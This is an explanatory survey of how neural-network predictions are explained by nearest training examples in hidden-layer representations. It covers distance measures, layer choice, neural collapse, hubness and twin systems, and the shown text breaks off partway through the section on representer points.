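# Explaining a neural network's predictions by the similar examples in its internal representations

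## What a neighbourhood inside a network is and what it is meant to explain

Example-based explanation explains a machine-learning model's prediction by showing a person whole examples, usually from the model's training data. One of its oldest forms for neural networks uses similarity. The network turns every input into a list of numbers, a program compares the new input's list with those of the training examples, and the person sees the examples whose lists are closest. For instance, a doctor with a prediction about one patient might see three earlier patients whom the network represents similarly. Example-based explanation is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make model outputs understandable. The main alternatives in that field are methods that mark which features of the input mattered, such as heat maps laid over an image.

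Suppose a network trained on labelled bird photographs is given a photograph of a small brown bird. It outputs "tree sparrow", and a screen shows three training photographs of tree sparrows beside the answer. The photograph whose label needs explaining is called the query. The most likely alternative label is "house sparrow". A tree sparrow has a chestnut crown and a black spot on a white cheek, while a male house sparrow has a grey crown and no spot.

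### From a photograph to a point

A network of this kind is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes the outputs of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation. If a layer has 512 units, one photograph produces an ordered list of 512 activations, called the photograph's activation vector at that layer. Training changes the weights until the output scores favour the right species more often, but nobody decides in advance what the activations in between should represent.

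An activation vector can serve as a set of coordinates. Each photograph then becomes a point in the layer's representation space, which has one dimension per unit, and the distance between two points measures how alike the two photographs are in that layer. Single units would be a poorer guide, because the space of activations as a whole seems to hold most of the semantic information, according to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The paper also reports that word-vector representations are stable only up to a rotation of the space, so an individual unit is unlikely to mean much. A rotation changes the coordinates but not the straight-line distances, so each point keeps the same nearest neighbours.

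The k-nearest neighbours rule (k-NN) does the search. Store the activation vector h(x) of every training photograph x, compute the vector h(q) of the query q, measure the distance from h(q) to each stored vector, and keep the k closest photographs. They are the query's neighbourhood. The simplest distance is the straight-line or Euclidean one:

d(q, x) = ‖h(q) − h(x)‖ = √( Σᵢ (hᵢ(q) − hᵢ(x))² )

In a layer with only three units, a query might sit at (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), one training photograph at (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) and another at (0.1, 0.9, 0.4). The distances from the query are 0.14 and 1.13, so the first photograph is much nearer. A k-NN classifier then predicts the most common label among the k nearest photographs, so two tree sparrows and a house sparrow give "tree sparrow". An explanation does not need this vote, because the network has already made its prediction and k-NN only finds the nearest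 photographs.

Why should points that lie close together get the same prediction? For the last hidden layer, the one just before the output, a short calculation gives the answer. A typical classifier computes the score of each species c as a weighted sum of that layer's activations, s_c(x) = w_c · h(x) + b_c, and outputs the species with the highest score. Let g(x) be the lead of tree sparrow over house sparrow, s_T(x) − s_H(x). Moving from the query to another photograph changes this lead by no more than the distance moved, times the length of the difference between the two weight vectors:

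|g(q) − g(x)| ≤ ‖w_T − w_H‖ · ‖h(q) − h(x)‖

If the query's lead is 6 and the weight vectors differ by a length of 2, then every photograph closer than 3 also scores higher for tree sparrow than for house sparrow. Each of the other species gives its own radius, and every photograph within the smallest radius gets the query's prediction. But k-NN returns the k closest photographs whether or not they fall inside that radius. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of explanations by real examples, warn that where training data are sparse, the retrieved cases may lie far from the query. The inequality also concerns only the network's prediction for the neighbour, which may differ from the label a person gave that photograph.

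The guarantee weakens at layers further from the output, because each later layer can turn a small distance into a large one. It is weakest at the input pixels, where *Intriguing properties of neural networks* showed that changes too small for a person to see can make a network misclassify an image.

Training also tends to bring inputs with the same label close together inside the network. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) plots the hidden-layer activations of 4,096 test inputs, coloured by which of ten labels each input carried. The activations were reduced to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The points formed clusters of a single colour. This is evidence for a tendency, and the paper says that inputs close together inside the network typically share a label, with exceptions. A two-dimensional plot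 of one layer does not show whether the three photographs nearest a particular query share its label.

### Where the idea came from

With medicine in mind, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed using the trained model as the distance metric for finding similar training cases. As Keane and Kenny (2019) describe it in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, the method explained a network's predictions of pneumonia deaths by computing the Euclidean distance between the patient's hidden-layer activation vector and that of every training case, then presenting the closest cases. A distance over the raw patient records would also have compared patients, but it would not have reflected what the network had learned. Keane and Kenny note that the 1999 paper reported no detailed results on how well the method worked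 and no user trials.

The same year, a South Korean group, Shin and Park, published a related method that compared examples by their input features and used the network only to weight each feature. One of their measures was the average size of the change in the network's prediction, across the training set, when a feature was set to zero. In the mid-2000s, Irish researchers fitted such weights separately around each query. These groups hardly cited one another. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found only 21 distinct systems that paired a network with a case-retrieval system to explain the network, and fewer than five papers with adequate user tests.

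Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, restated the 1999 proposal for deep networks. He suggested using a trained network's hidden activations to find the k nearest neighbours of any input. For example, a model's classification of a tumour as malignant could be explained by showing other tumours that it represents similarly. Lipton counted this as a post-hoc explanation, one that a separate procedure computes after the prediction. He distinguished such explanations from transparency, which means understanding the mechanism by which the model works. Post-hoc explanations are attractive because they don't require giving up an accurate network. He also cautioned that people may end up optimising them to be "misleading but plausible".

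### Four things an example can be offered as

The word "because" in the tumour sentence could refer to any of at least four reasons for showing a training photograph beside the query. Each reason has its own relevance metric, a way of scoring how relevant a training example is to the query.

A case is in the neighbourhood because its activation vector lies close to the query's. It can support a prediction or help explain a mistake. Keane and Kenny give the example of a network that read a handwritten 6 as a 0. The image's nearest neighbours were training images that looked like a 6 but were labelled 0. A person who sees those neighbours learns that some of the training data may be mislabelled.

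A training case is influential if removing it from the training set, or changing its weight, would change the network's output on the query. Influence depends on the case's effect on training, so the case need not resemble the query. Poché and colleagues note that the standard influence estimate favours points with a high training loss, so outliers can dominate. A blurred photo of a house sparrow with the wrong label might well be such an outlier.

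A prototype represents a class, or part of one, regardless of the query. For example, a typical tree sparrow might represent its species. People often select prototypes without using the model, although some classifiers use prototypes to calculate their predictions.

A contrasting case is an example for which the network predicts a different species than it does for the query. In the natural version, which uses only real photographs, it is the closest such photograph in the training set. If f(x) is the network's prediction for x, this is the x with the smallest d(q, x) among those with f(x) ≠ f(q). In the example, it would probably be a house sparrow in a similar pose. Its distance from the query gives an idea of how far away the boundary between the two labels lies, but only a rough one if that distance is large.

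One photograph can fill several of these roles at once. The nearest tree sparrow may also have influenced the prediction. But a k-NN search shows only that the photographs are similar, so it doesn't justify a caption such as "the network decided this on the basis of these photographs", which implies influence.

### What a person needs from the examples

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed over 250 social science publications to find out how people explain things to one another. People ask why one event happened instead of another. They expect an explanation to give one or two causes out of many, and they find statistical relationships less satisfying than causes. They also tailor explanations to what they think the listener already believes.

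Much of this applies to the bird example. Someone who doubts the label wants to know why it is "tree sparrow" and not "house sparrow", and three tree sparrows don't explain why it isn't "house sparrow". Adding the nearest house sparrow lets the viewer compare the cheeks. Explanations should also be selective, which favours a small k. Three hundred neighbours would describe the region around the query far better than three, but nobody would look through them. *Human-in-the-loop model explanation via verbatim boundary identification in generated neighborhoods* (2021) similarly requires a neighbourhood's members to be semantically close to the query and few enough for a person to learn from.

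Closeness in meaning is the harder condition to meet, because distance is measured in the network's own representations. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering* (2020) says that "humans need not agree" with its similarity measure. A viewer may see no connection between the three photographs shown and the query, and *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) warns that examples can confuse or mislead when the metric does not correspond to human intuition. A viewer may also see the wrong connection. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round, where a person may credit the colour although the model matched them by shape. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, already considered it inadequate to simply present the nearest neighbour, and wanted cases chosen for their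 usefulness in an explanation. Visible resemblance does matter to people. In *Cases Are King*, a user study of explanations by cases, the similarity of the earlier case to the new situation affected how convincing participants found the explanation and how much they trusted it.

Lastly, the person usually has a decision to make. A birdwatcher has to choose whether to enter the sighting in a survey of a declining species. The 2020 clustering paper proposes judging similar examples by whether they make people more inclined to accept the model's prediction, correct or not. This measures persuasion, so it is an odd standard for the birdwatcher, who needs to accept the right labels and reject the wrong ones.

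### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of a case in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that misrepresents the model's reasoning.

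Suppose the bird network has learned a shortcut. Most of its training photographs of tree sparrows came from one garden, and its score for "tree sparrow" depends largely on the wooden feeder in the background. If a separate program that compares birds by their plumage chooses the three examples, they all show a chestnut crown and a black cheek spot. The viewer concludes that the network recognised these markings. That explanation is plausible, but it isn't faithful, because the score depends largely on the feeder. If the examples come from a search of the network's own last hidden layer instead, the neighbours might be a tree sparrow, a greenfinch and a house sparrow, all on the same feeder. This explanation is faithful because it reflects what the score depends on, but many viewers would find it implausible and dismiss it as a malfunction.

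Even the second set of photographs doesn't show which shared feature led the network to represent them alike. The distance sums differences over all 512 units into one number, so it can establish that the representations are similar without identifying the reason. Viewers have to supply the reason themselves, and those who know birds will tend to supply one about birds.

Some critics go further and doubt that similar cases can faithfully explain an ordinary network's predictions at all. Dodge (2022) argues in *Position* that case-based explanation is sound only when the classifier is itself k-NN or something like it, since otherwise the explanation attributes to the classifier a structure that it lacks. The bird network labels the query by multiplying and adding, without consulting stored photographs, so the objection seems decisive against the claim that "the network compared your bird with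 these". It has less force against the weaker claim that the network maps these photographs to nearly the same point as your bird, because in the last hidden layer that point determines the output. It is unclear, though, how much the weaker claim explains.

One way to test faithfulness is to check whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes this standard for language models' explanations of their own answers. In the sparrow example, a viewer who has seen the three birds on the feeder should be able to guess that the network will also label a house sparrow on that feeder "tree sparrow". Predicting the network's answer is a different task from naming the bird correctly. To show why the difference matters, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is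 right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task with this system but would learn nothing about how the model reached its answers.

Nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, so every such test is a proxy that relies on its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere, since an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They call instead for measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input space. For example, nearest neighbours might reflect the network's workings fairly well for sparrows in an open field but poorly for sparrows on a feeder.

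## How the layer and the distance measure decide which examples are neighbours

Two people can search the same network for the neighbours of the same sparrow photograph and get different results if they choose different layers or distance measures. The layer determines which activation vectors they compare, and the distance measure turns each pair of vectors into a single number. The rest is standard k-NN, which stores the training vectors, compares the query's vector with each of them, and keeps the k closest.

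### Three measures and three different neighbours

Write q and x for the activation vectors of the query and of a training photograph, and ‖x‖ for the length of x. Three measures are in common use:

Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance used so far: ‖q − x‖

Dot product: q · x = Σᵢ qᵢ xᵢ

Cosine similarity: cos(q, x) = (q · x) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖)

The closest neighbour is the example with the smallest Euclidean distance to the query, or the largest dot product or cosine similarity with it, depending on the measure used. Suppose a layer has only two units, the query's activations are (2, 1), and the training set contains three photographs.

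| Stored point | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2.2, 0.8) | **0.28** | 0.993 | 5.2 |
| B (6, 3) | 4.47 | **1.000** | 15 |
| C (10, 0) | 8.06 | 0.894 | **20** |

Each measure gives a different nearest neighbour. Euclidean distance gives A, which lies closest to the query. Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length, so it gives B, which points in the same direction as the query but is three times as long. The dot product favours longer vectors and gives C. An exact copy of the query would have a dot product of only 5 with it and rank behind all three.

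The measures are closely related, since

‖q − x‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2 q · x.

The term ‖q‖² is the same for every stored photograph, so ranking by Euclidean distance is the same as ranking by the dot product minus half the squared length of the stored vector x. The subtraction penalises long vectors. If all the stored vectors have the same length, Euclidean distance, the dot product and cosine similarity give the same ranking. People often ensure this by normalising, or dividing each vector by its length. Cosine similarity gives the same ranking as Euclidean distance between normalised vectors.

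Whether a vector's length should count depends on how the network uses it. Suppose these two units form the last hidden layer, and the lead of "tree sparrow" over "house sparrow" is three times the second activation minus the first. The lead is 1 for the query, 0.2 for A, 3 for B and −10 for C. The network therefore labels A and B tree sparrows, like the query, with less confidence for A and more for B, and labels C a house sparrow. B shares the query's label because its vector is a stretched copy of the query's. If the scores have no added constants, stretching a vector multiplies every lead by the same factor and leaves the winner unchanged. The example with the highest dot product need not share the query's label, and here it is C, which the network labels as the other species.

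### Which layer agrees with the network

One way to choose a layer is to check whether the neighbours' labels match the network's predictions. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, ran this check on two image classifiers, one for the handwritten digits of MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and horses. For each dataset they took 1,000 test images, spread equally over the classes, and found each image's nearest training image by cosine similarity at several layers. They then counted how often that neighbour's label matched the network's prediction.

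| Network | Depth, from input to output | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | First convolution | 0.962 |
| | Second convolution, with pooling | 0.977 |
| | Third convolution | 0.979 |
| | Fourth convolution, with pooling | 0.983 |
| | First fully connected layer | 0.995 |
| | Second fully connected layer | 0.997 |
| | Third fully connected layer | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | First convolution | 0.328 |
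| | After three blocks of layers | 0.756 |
| | Average pooling | 0.877 |
| | Fully connected layer | 0.881 |

Agreement rises with depth in both networks. Yadav and Chaudhuri concluded that the last layer is the best place to look for neighbours, so they used it when they later tested removing the neighbours from the training data. The MNIST column supports that conclusion only weakly, because digits with the same label look so alike that even the first layer reaches 0.962, which leaves little room for improvement. The CIFAR-10 column is more informative, since chance would give about 0.1. But most of its rise comes early, and the final step from 0.877 to 0.881 is a difference of four images out of 1,000. Even at the best layer, 119 of the 1,000 queries had a nearest neighbour whose label differed from the network's prediction. A user shown such a neighbour as an explanation would reasonably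 take it as evidence against the prediction.

Label agreement is also easy to achieve. A program that picked a random training image with the predicted label would score a perfect 1.0 and explain almost nothing. The measure can show that a layer separates the classes as the network does, but not whether the chosen tree sparrow is a better match for the query than the thousands of other tree sparrows.

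*Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering* used Euclidean distance to find the neighbours of CIFAR-10 images in the layer that feeds the final decision. These neighbours tended to belong to the query's class without looking like the query. Early layers instead matched images by appearance, grouping a cat with a frog because both had a similar outline and greyish-green colours. The paper therefore combines layers. It compresses the activations of each of four layers to 20 numbers, scales the results to a common length so that no layer dominates, and adds up the distances with weights that the user sets. With equal weights, the neighbours shared both the class and the look of the query.

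That compromise makes the explanation less faithful to the network. The compressed layers came with their own simplified model, which reproduced 92.3% of the original network's predictions on test images. Weights chosen because the results look good to a person are also tuned for plausibility rather than faithfulness. A network's output depends on its early layers only through the later ones. If the background colour is detectable in an early layer but not in the last, matching on it produces a neighbour that looks convincing because of a feature the prediction doesn't depend on.

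### How training erases differences within a class

The loss of visual detail in late layers follows from what training rewards. The output layer needs to tell a tree sparrow from a house sparrow, and has no use for the difference between two tree sparrows. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how far this goes. They trained 480 image classifiers, with three types of network on seven datasets, and kept going long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. During this extra training, four things happened in the last hidden layer, which together they call neural collapse:

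1. The activation vectors of all training images in a class converge on the class mean, the average vector of that class.
2. The class means spread out until every pair is equally far apart. Measured from the overall mean, they have equal lengths, and the cosine between any two of the C classes approaches −1/(C − 1).
3. The weight vector that the output layer uses for each class lines up with that class's mean.
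4. The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

To see what this does to a neighbour search, write the vector of a training image x in class c as the class mean plus a remainder, h(x) = μ_c + e_x. Its squared distance from the query is then

‖h(q) − h(x)‖² = ‖h(q) − μ_c‖² − 2 (h(q) − μ_c) · e_x + ‖e_x‖².

The first term on the right is the same for every tree sparrow in the training set, so only the other two terms can rank one tree sparrow above another. Both approach zero as the remainders do. At complete collapse, all the tree sparrows tie, and which three the program returns depends only on how its sort breaks ties.

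Contrasting cases, the most similar examples from other classes, also become less useful. If all the class means are equally far apart, a typical house sparrow is no closer to a typical tree sparrow than a typical heron is. Papyan and colleagues count this symmetry as a benefit because no two classes are then especially prone to confusion. But it removes the information needed to identify the house sparrow as the most similar bird of another species.

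The fourth property partly answers Dodge's objection that neighbours attribute to the network a structure it lacks. A fully collapsed network does decide as if it compared the query with stored points, each the average of a whole class. Papyan and colleagues found that, on test images, disagreement between the network and this nearest-mean rule fell towards zero as training went on. The result supports telling a user that the bird lies closest to the network's average tree sparrow, but it doesn't support treating any single photograph as special.

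How much the collapse matters in practice is less clear than the equation suggests. A k-NN search uses only the order of the distances, so shrinking every remainder by the same factor does not affect the result. The collapse matters if the remainders no longer contain structure, only noise. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and training a network on the five coarse labels. They then clustered its activation vectors without using labels. The clusters recovered the original ten classes with 93% accuracy on test images, nearly as good as an ordinary classifier trained on all ten. The network had therefore still separated kinds of object that shared a label. However, the two original classes in a pair may differ far more than two tree sparrows do, and the experiment does not establish that subtler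 differences, such as pose or plumage, survive equally well.

*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists several preconditions for collapse, including that training continues past zero error and that the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions. A last hidden layer with 512 units could hold up to 513 species in the fully symmetric arrangement, but a language model that predicts the next word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands usually has far too few dimensions. Papyan and colleagues measured the shrinking spread on training images, so a photograph from outside the training set may be some distance from every class mean.

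### Layer choice in transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which process a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce an activation vector for every token at every layer. To find a sentence's neighbours, one must therefore also choose how to represent the sentence by a single vector. A common choice is the last token's vector.

For these models, an intermediate layer often works better than the last one. *Layer by Layer* (2025) ran the tasks of MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings, on every layer of three models. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway up. The paper attributes this to middle layers having discarded low-level noise without yet compressing away too much of the content. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate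 Representations* (2026) reviews similar findings for vision. For example, in networks trained to colour black-and-white images, middle layers were more useful for classification than late ones.

The embedding studies and Yadav and Chaudhuri tested different things, so their results need not conflict. Yadav and Chaudhuri tested which layer's neighbours share the network's own prediction, using networks trained on exactly the labels they compared. The embedding studies tested which layer is most useful for some other task. Training a language model to predict the next token makes its last layer separate likely continuations, and two sentences about the same subject can continue with quite different words. A middle layer is better for finding texts on the same topic. To explain why the model produced a particular word, there is better reason to use a layer near the end, because the activations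 there determine the word, even if a reader sees little in common between the sentences found. None of the embedding studies measured how well neighbours explain a prediction.

Depth also affects the distance measure. According to research summarised in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026), the vectors in deeper layers of language models tend to crowd into a narrow cone. When vectors point in roughly the same direction, every pair of texts has a high cosine similarity, even pairs with nothing in common. The program still returns the three nearest examples, but a similarity as high as 0.95 may be close to the average for two texts picked at random.

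### Hubs: the same neighbour for everyone

A neighbour search can also fail by returning the same few examples whatever the query is. Points that are near neighbours of very many others are called hubs. The standard way to find them is to count how many queries have each stored point x among their k nearest neighbours. This count is the k-occurrence, N_k(x).

Hubs can appear even when the data contain no special points, because distances between points become nearly equal in many dimensions. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with 10,000 Euclidean distances between random points. The distances range from small to large in three dimensions, but in 300 dimensions none is below 20 and most are around 25. Tiny differences then decide which point is nearest. If all vectors are measured from the average of the data,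 two random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. The dot product of a query q and a stored point x is therefore close to zero, and the squared distance between them is roughly ‖q‖² + ‖x‖². As a result, the stored point with the smallest ‖x‖, the one closest to the average, is nearest to almost every query.

With the dot product, long vectors have the advantage instead, and a single example can be a neighbour of most queries. In *Instance-Based Neural Dependency Parsing*, Ouchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2021) built systems that analyse grammar by linking words, such as "wrote" to its object "novels", and that could justify each link by showing the most similar links from the training data. The test used 25,148 query links and 204,585 stored ones. If each query's neighbourhood is its 10 nearest stored links, a stored link appears in about 1.2 neighbourhoods on average. In one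 system that used the dot product, a single link, to the word "find" in a sentence beginning "Please find", appeared in 19,407 neighbourhoods, or 77% of them. It was the nearest match both for a link inside the name "Jennifer M. Anderson" and for one inside the phrase "after all".

In the matching system that used cosine similarity, which normalises the vectors, no link appeared more than 82 times. A second pair of systems, trained from the start to decide by comparing links, showed the same pattern, with a maximum of 22,493 for the dot product and 34 for cosine. The cosine systems' neighbours also shared the query's grammatical role far more often. Normalisation at search time may not fully explain these differences, because the cosine systems also used cosine during training. Ouchi and colleagues suspect that vector length causes the hubs, but leave the analysis to later work. They also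 found that changing the measure after training can lower accuracy. When a parser trained with ordinary weights had to decide by summing cosine similarities to stored links, its accuracy at finding links fell from 96.4% to 93.0% on the English Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed sentences, and from 94.1% to 57.7% on Russian.

Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five large language models. They took 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections, represented each passage by the last-layer vector of its last token, and found its ten nearest passages. They called a passage a hub if it appeared in at least 100 neighbourhoods, ten times the average. The results for one collection, Pile10k, show that normalising does not always remove hubs.

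| Model | Hubs, Euclidean distance | Hubs after normalising | Largest k-occurrence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 404 | 156 | 887 → 455 |
| Mistral-7B | 292 | 201 | 2,723 → 596 |
| OPT-6.7B | 181 | 180 | 700 → 707 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85 | 34 | 279 → 164 |
| OLMo-7B | 41 | 41 | 220 → 220 |

Normalising removed more than half the hubs in Pythia and Llama but had almost no effect on OPT or OLMo. This may be because the last-layer vectors of OPT and OLMo already had nearly equal lengths. The gains are also smaller than in the parsing study, which switched to cosine from the dot product rather than from Euclidean distance. Euclidean distance already penalises long vectors, so replacing it with cosine changes less.

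Nielsen and colleagues found the hubs among the neighbours of passages with largely unrelated meanings. They recommend applying one of the published methods for reducing hubs before using such distances. Training seems to produce the hubs in Pythia, since on the same collection the model had none after 512 training steps and 77 after 4,000.

The same study found a different kind of hub in the comparison a language model makes when it predicts a word, between the vector of the text so far and a vector for each token in the vocabulary. These hubs are common tokens such as "the" and the comma, and they are often correct guesses. When Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% otherwise. Hubs do harm in the comparison between two passages, which an explanation by neighbours relies on but the model never makes when it predicts a word. A reader who checks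 a single prediction will find a hub hard to detect, because they see one plausible-looking example and not the thousands of other explanations in which it appears. The developer can find it by computing N_k over a sample of queries.

### Neighbours defined by which neurons fire

All these measures depend on the size of the activations. *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision* (Chang, Kwon and Choi, 2024) uses only whether each neuron's activation is above zero. It records a 1 for the neuron if so and a 0 otherwise, and calls the resulting string of digits the configuration. The configuration distance between two images is the number of digits that differ.

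Comparing images by which neurons they turn on has a mathematical basis. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As long as the same neurons stay on, everything such a network does from a given layer to the output reduces to a single linear formula, Wx + b. Two images that turn on the same neurons in all the layers above therefore share the same W and b. Images that are close in Euclidean distance may still differ in the states of many neurons, and then different formulas apply to them.

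Exact matches are rare with thousands of neurons, so Chang and colleagues loosen the requirement. Their method builds what they call a Relaxed Decision Region around a query:

1. Find the k images with the smallest configuration distance, counting the query itself. They suggest a k between 5 and 10.
2. Keep only the neurons that are in the same state for all k images.
3. For each of these neurons, compare how often it is on among the k images with how often it is on in the rest of the training data. Select the t neurons with the largest difference, where t is between 9 and 15.
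4. Return every image in which all t selected neurons are in the required state.

The number of examples therefore varies, whereas k-NN fixes it in advance. A smaller t gives a looser region and a more general theme.

For a photograph of a stage, the four nearest images by cosine included a prayer rug, which ranked 376th by configuration distance. None of the four nearest by Euclidean distance was among the 1,000 nearest by configuration distance. Chang and colleagues present these ranks as compelling evidence for their measure, but this is circular, because they use configuration distance to judge its competitors. Their pet experiment is better evidence. They trained networks only to tell cats from dogs, then checked how often the retrieved images showed the same breed as the query. With a ResNet50 network, the share was 0.17 for Euclidean neighbours, 0.23 for cosine, 0.33 for configuration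 distance and 0.41 for the full method, so even the full method retrieved mostly other breeds. With a smaller network, MobileNetV2, the full method scored 0.35 with either configuration distance or cosine.

The method's more distinctive advantage is that it returns a short list of neurons along with the images, which an ordinary distance does not. With ten selected neurons, a program can highlight the parts of each image that activate them. In one case, the network had mislabelled a French bulldog as a Saluki, which is a tall, slender hound. Chang and colleagues compared the query's region with images of real French bulldogs, and the selected neurons responded to long legs, which are typical of Salukis. A person still has to interpret the highlighted patches as "long legs", but this is a narrower guess than one made from whole photographs.

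Reducing activations to on and off also loses information. A neuron at 0.01 counts as different from one at zero but the same as one at 10. Two examples with the same configuration can also get different predictions, since a single linear formula can favour "tree sparrow" for one image and "house sparrow" for another. And many recent transformers use smooth activation functions, which have no sharp point at which a neuron switches on, so in those models examples with the same configuration no longer share exactly the same linear formula.

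## Dividing a prediction among the training examples

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity treat all the units of a layer alike, but the output layer multiplies each activation by a different weight. A unit whose weight is close to zero hardly affects the score, however much its activation varies. Two photographs can therefore be far apart because of units that hardly affect the score, or close together despite a difference in the one unit that determines the label.

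Four post-hoc methods are meant to tie the examples more closely to the prediction. Some divide the network's own output among the examples. Others build a simpler model with similar outputs and take the examples from that model. Those examples explain the network only if the simpler model reaches its outputs in a similar way to the network, which similar outputs alone don't establish.

### Twin systems

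Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, paired a neural network with a k-NN search over the same training data and called the pair a twin system. Where the early South Korean method gave each input feature one weight for the whole dataset, Kenny and Keane weight every case separately. When the output layer comes directly after the layer used for the search, the steps are:

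1. Run a training photograph x through the network and note the species c that it predicts.
2. Multiply each activation by the weight that connects it to the output for c. The product, w_{c,i} hᵢ(x), is the contribution of unit i.
3. Store the list of contributions instead of the activation vector, and repeat for every training photograph.
4. Compute the query's contributions in the same way, then run an ordinary k-NN search on the contributions.

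Suppose the layer has two units, with weights (0.2, 2) for tree sparrow and (1, 0.5) for house sparrow. The query's activations are (2, 2), so it scores 4.4 for tree sparrow and 3 for house sparrow. The two units' contributions to the tree sparrow score are (0.4, 4).

| Photograph | Activations | Network's label | Distance between activations | Contributions | Distance between contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
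| D | (2, 1.5) | tree sparrow | **0.50** | (0.4, 3) | 1.00 |
| E | (1, 2) | tree sparrow | 1.00 | (0.2, 4) | **0.20** |
| F | (2.4, 1.2) | house sparrow | 0.89 | (2.4, 0.6) | 3.94 |

Plain distance ranks D first, then F, then E. Ranking by contribution puts E first, because E differs from the query only in the first unit, which barely affects the tree sparrow score. F falls to last place. F would be last even with the tree sparrow weights, which give it a distance of 1.60, but the network labels F a house sparrow, so step 2 uses the house sparrow weights, which increase the distance to 3.94.

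If several layers lie between the searched layer and the output, no single weight connects a unit to a species. In that case, Kenny and Keane estimate the contributions with DeepLIFT, which works backwards from the output score and assigns each unit a share of it, measured against a reference activation of zero.

They judged their twins by agreement, the share of test cases in which the k-NN prediction matches the network's. On seven tabular datasets about subjects such as credit default and breast cancer, a search on the raw input features agreed with the network 91.1% of the time on average, while a search on DeepLIFT contributions agreed 99.0% of the time. Methods with one weight per feature scored 94% to 95%. The gap was wider for image networks, where plain activations averaged 84.9% and contributions 99.6%. In the hardest test, on CIFAR-10 images with features from a 572-layer network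 trained on other photographs, agreement rose from 70.5% with activations to 98.4% with contributions.

These figures make the method look better than it is, because the stored vectors already contain the network's answers. The network's label for a training image determines which weights multiply its activations. Before the test, Kenny and Keane also removed every training image that the network misclassified, so this label is also the one the image adds to the vote. (They report that leaving those images in lowered agreement but did not appreciably change the ranking of the methods.) Four of the tabular datasets had only two classes and a network with a single output, so every example's activations were multiplied by the same weights. On these datasets, agreement averaged 98.3% for contributions and 94.7% for the unweighted search. On the other three, it averaged 100% and 86.3%. The weighting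 seems to help by itself, but by less than the overall averages suggest. Kenny and Keane noticed that the method did better on multi-class tasks and thought the extra output weights might separate the classes more finely.

Using only the weights of the predicted class also causes a problem. Suppose a unit that responds to feathers has a weight of 5 for both tree sparrow and house sparrow. It adds the same amount to both scores, so it can't affect the choice between them, but its large contributions may dominate the distance. To explain why the network predicted tree sparrow and not house sparrow, it would make more sense to multiply the activations by the difference between the two weight vectors, w_T − w_H.

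Unlike a plain distance, contributions show which unit mattered most, so the part of the image it responds to can be highlighted. Kenny and Keane highlighted this area in a handwritten 4 that the network read correctly and in its three neighbours. The area was the gap at the top of the digit, which a stroke closes in the nearest image from another class, a 9. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) later tested how neighbours found by a twin system affect people's judgements of the network's mistakes.

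The k-NN half of a twin system is designed as a substitute for the network. Kenny and Keane describe the approach as closer to justifying an output than to making the system transparent. In *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) go further, proposing that a single k-NN twin can stand in for the entire network and mimic its predictive logic. They cite the high agreement between the two as evidence, but agreement measures only whether their answers match. The twin also needs the network to compute every contribution before it can search, so it is hard to regard the twin as an independent account of how the network works.

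### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, start from the network's score and show that, under certain conditions, it equals a sum with one term for each training example. The main condition concerns training. The quantity that training minimises must include a penalty on the squared size of the output layer's weights, known as L2 regularisation. If W is the matrix of those weights, L(xᵢ) the loss on training example i, n the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty, training minimises

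(1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ) + λ‖W‖².

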